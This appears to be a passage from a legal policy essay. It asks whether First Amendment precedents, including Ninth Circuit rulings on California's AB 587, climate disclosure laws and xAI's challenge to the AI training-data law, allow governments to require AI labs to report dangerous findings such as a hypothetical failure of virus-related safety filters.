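The judges suggested that California could instead ask whether a company moderated certain categories of content, without making the company define them. They also mentioned asking for a sample of removed posts without the reasons for the removals. Goldman objects in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that the court acknowledged these alternatives might be unconstitutional too.

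Deciding what counts as hate speech involves a contested political judgment. A law requiring a lab to explain how much catastrophic risk it considers acceptable would be closer to AB 587 than a law requiring test results.

The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction on November 9, 2026, in a 2–1 ruling on two California climate laws. It let the state keep requiring large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated these figures as commercial speech, comparing them to "product warnings in capital markets". The judges applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the lenient test would have been enough.

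But the Ninth Circuit found that California probably couldn't make companies publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Those reports required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, along with value judgments about business strategy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The court found that the rule on emissions by suppliers and customers probably failed too, because it concerned other people's conduct.

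The ruling isn't final, because the court decided only which side was likely to win. It left a lower court to consider whether the valid emissions rules can stand without the invalid one. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have blocked all the rules, reasoning that emissions figures don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful.

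If the ruling stands, it will strengthen the constitutional case for requiring companies to report specific findings rather than general assessments. Even the virus report goes beyond facts such as test scores, since its entry on the path to harm is partly a prediction. A careful law would require the facts and invite the company to add its predictions and opinions.

The climate-risk reporting requirement failed in court partly because California could have regulated emissions directly. By the same reasoning, ordering a lab to repair its filters may raise less of a free speech problem than ordering it to publish its opinion of the danger.

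### Whether confidentiality helps in court

A reporting requirement may be unconstitutional even if the reports go to officials instead of the public. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit considered a California law on children's online safety that required companies to assess how their services might harm children and to give these assessments to the Attorney General on request. The law kept the assessments confidential, but the court still held that the requirement "falls well short of satisfying strict First Amendment scrutiny", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

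A confidential, factual report should have a better chance. The company doesn't have to give customers a message it disagrees with, and it doesn't lose its trade secrets to rivals. But the emissions rule survived partly because investors could use the figures, and investors wouldn't see a confidential report, so the state would have to defend the report as a way to protect public safety. For the virus finding, public safety is about as strong an interest as a government can have, and a short factual report to a few officials is a fairly narrow way to pursue it.

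A pending case may settle more of this question. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company relies on the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments as well as the First, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Tyler Whitmer and Ben Rashkovich dispute the claim about secrets in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026). They compare the summary to an ingredient label and note that the law doesn't require companies to reveal code, model weights or proprietary trade secrets.

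On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional. In xAI's appeal, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

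The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had published no decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A win for California would strengthen the case for making labs publish facts about their models. If xAI won on trade secrets, that would do less damage to confidential reporting, because xAI objects to the law making the information public.

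### Publishing a danger and reporting it

Most of the objection is to publishing reports, and often only to when they are published. On May 11, the day the company files the hypothetical virus report, an attacker could use the entries on the finding, the failing filters and the steps taken. Once the company had repaired the filters and other labs had checked their models, it could publish nearly all of the report. It could withdraw its March conclusion immediately, because customers shouldn't have to rely on a safety claim that the company knows is wrong. The company doesn't need to hide any of the entries from a few vetted officials.

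The remaining objections apply to reporting of any kind. Hackers could break into the office's systems, an employee could leak the report, or officials could use it against a company they disliked. These risks are good reasons to keep reports short, restrict who reads them and limit what the government may do with them. But they are weak reasons not to report, since the company already keeps far more dangerous details on its own systems, where hackers and disloyal employees can also look for them.
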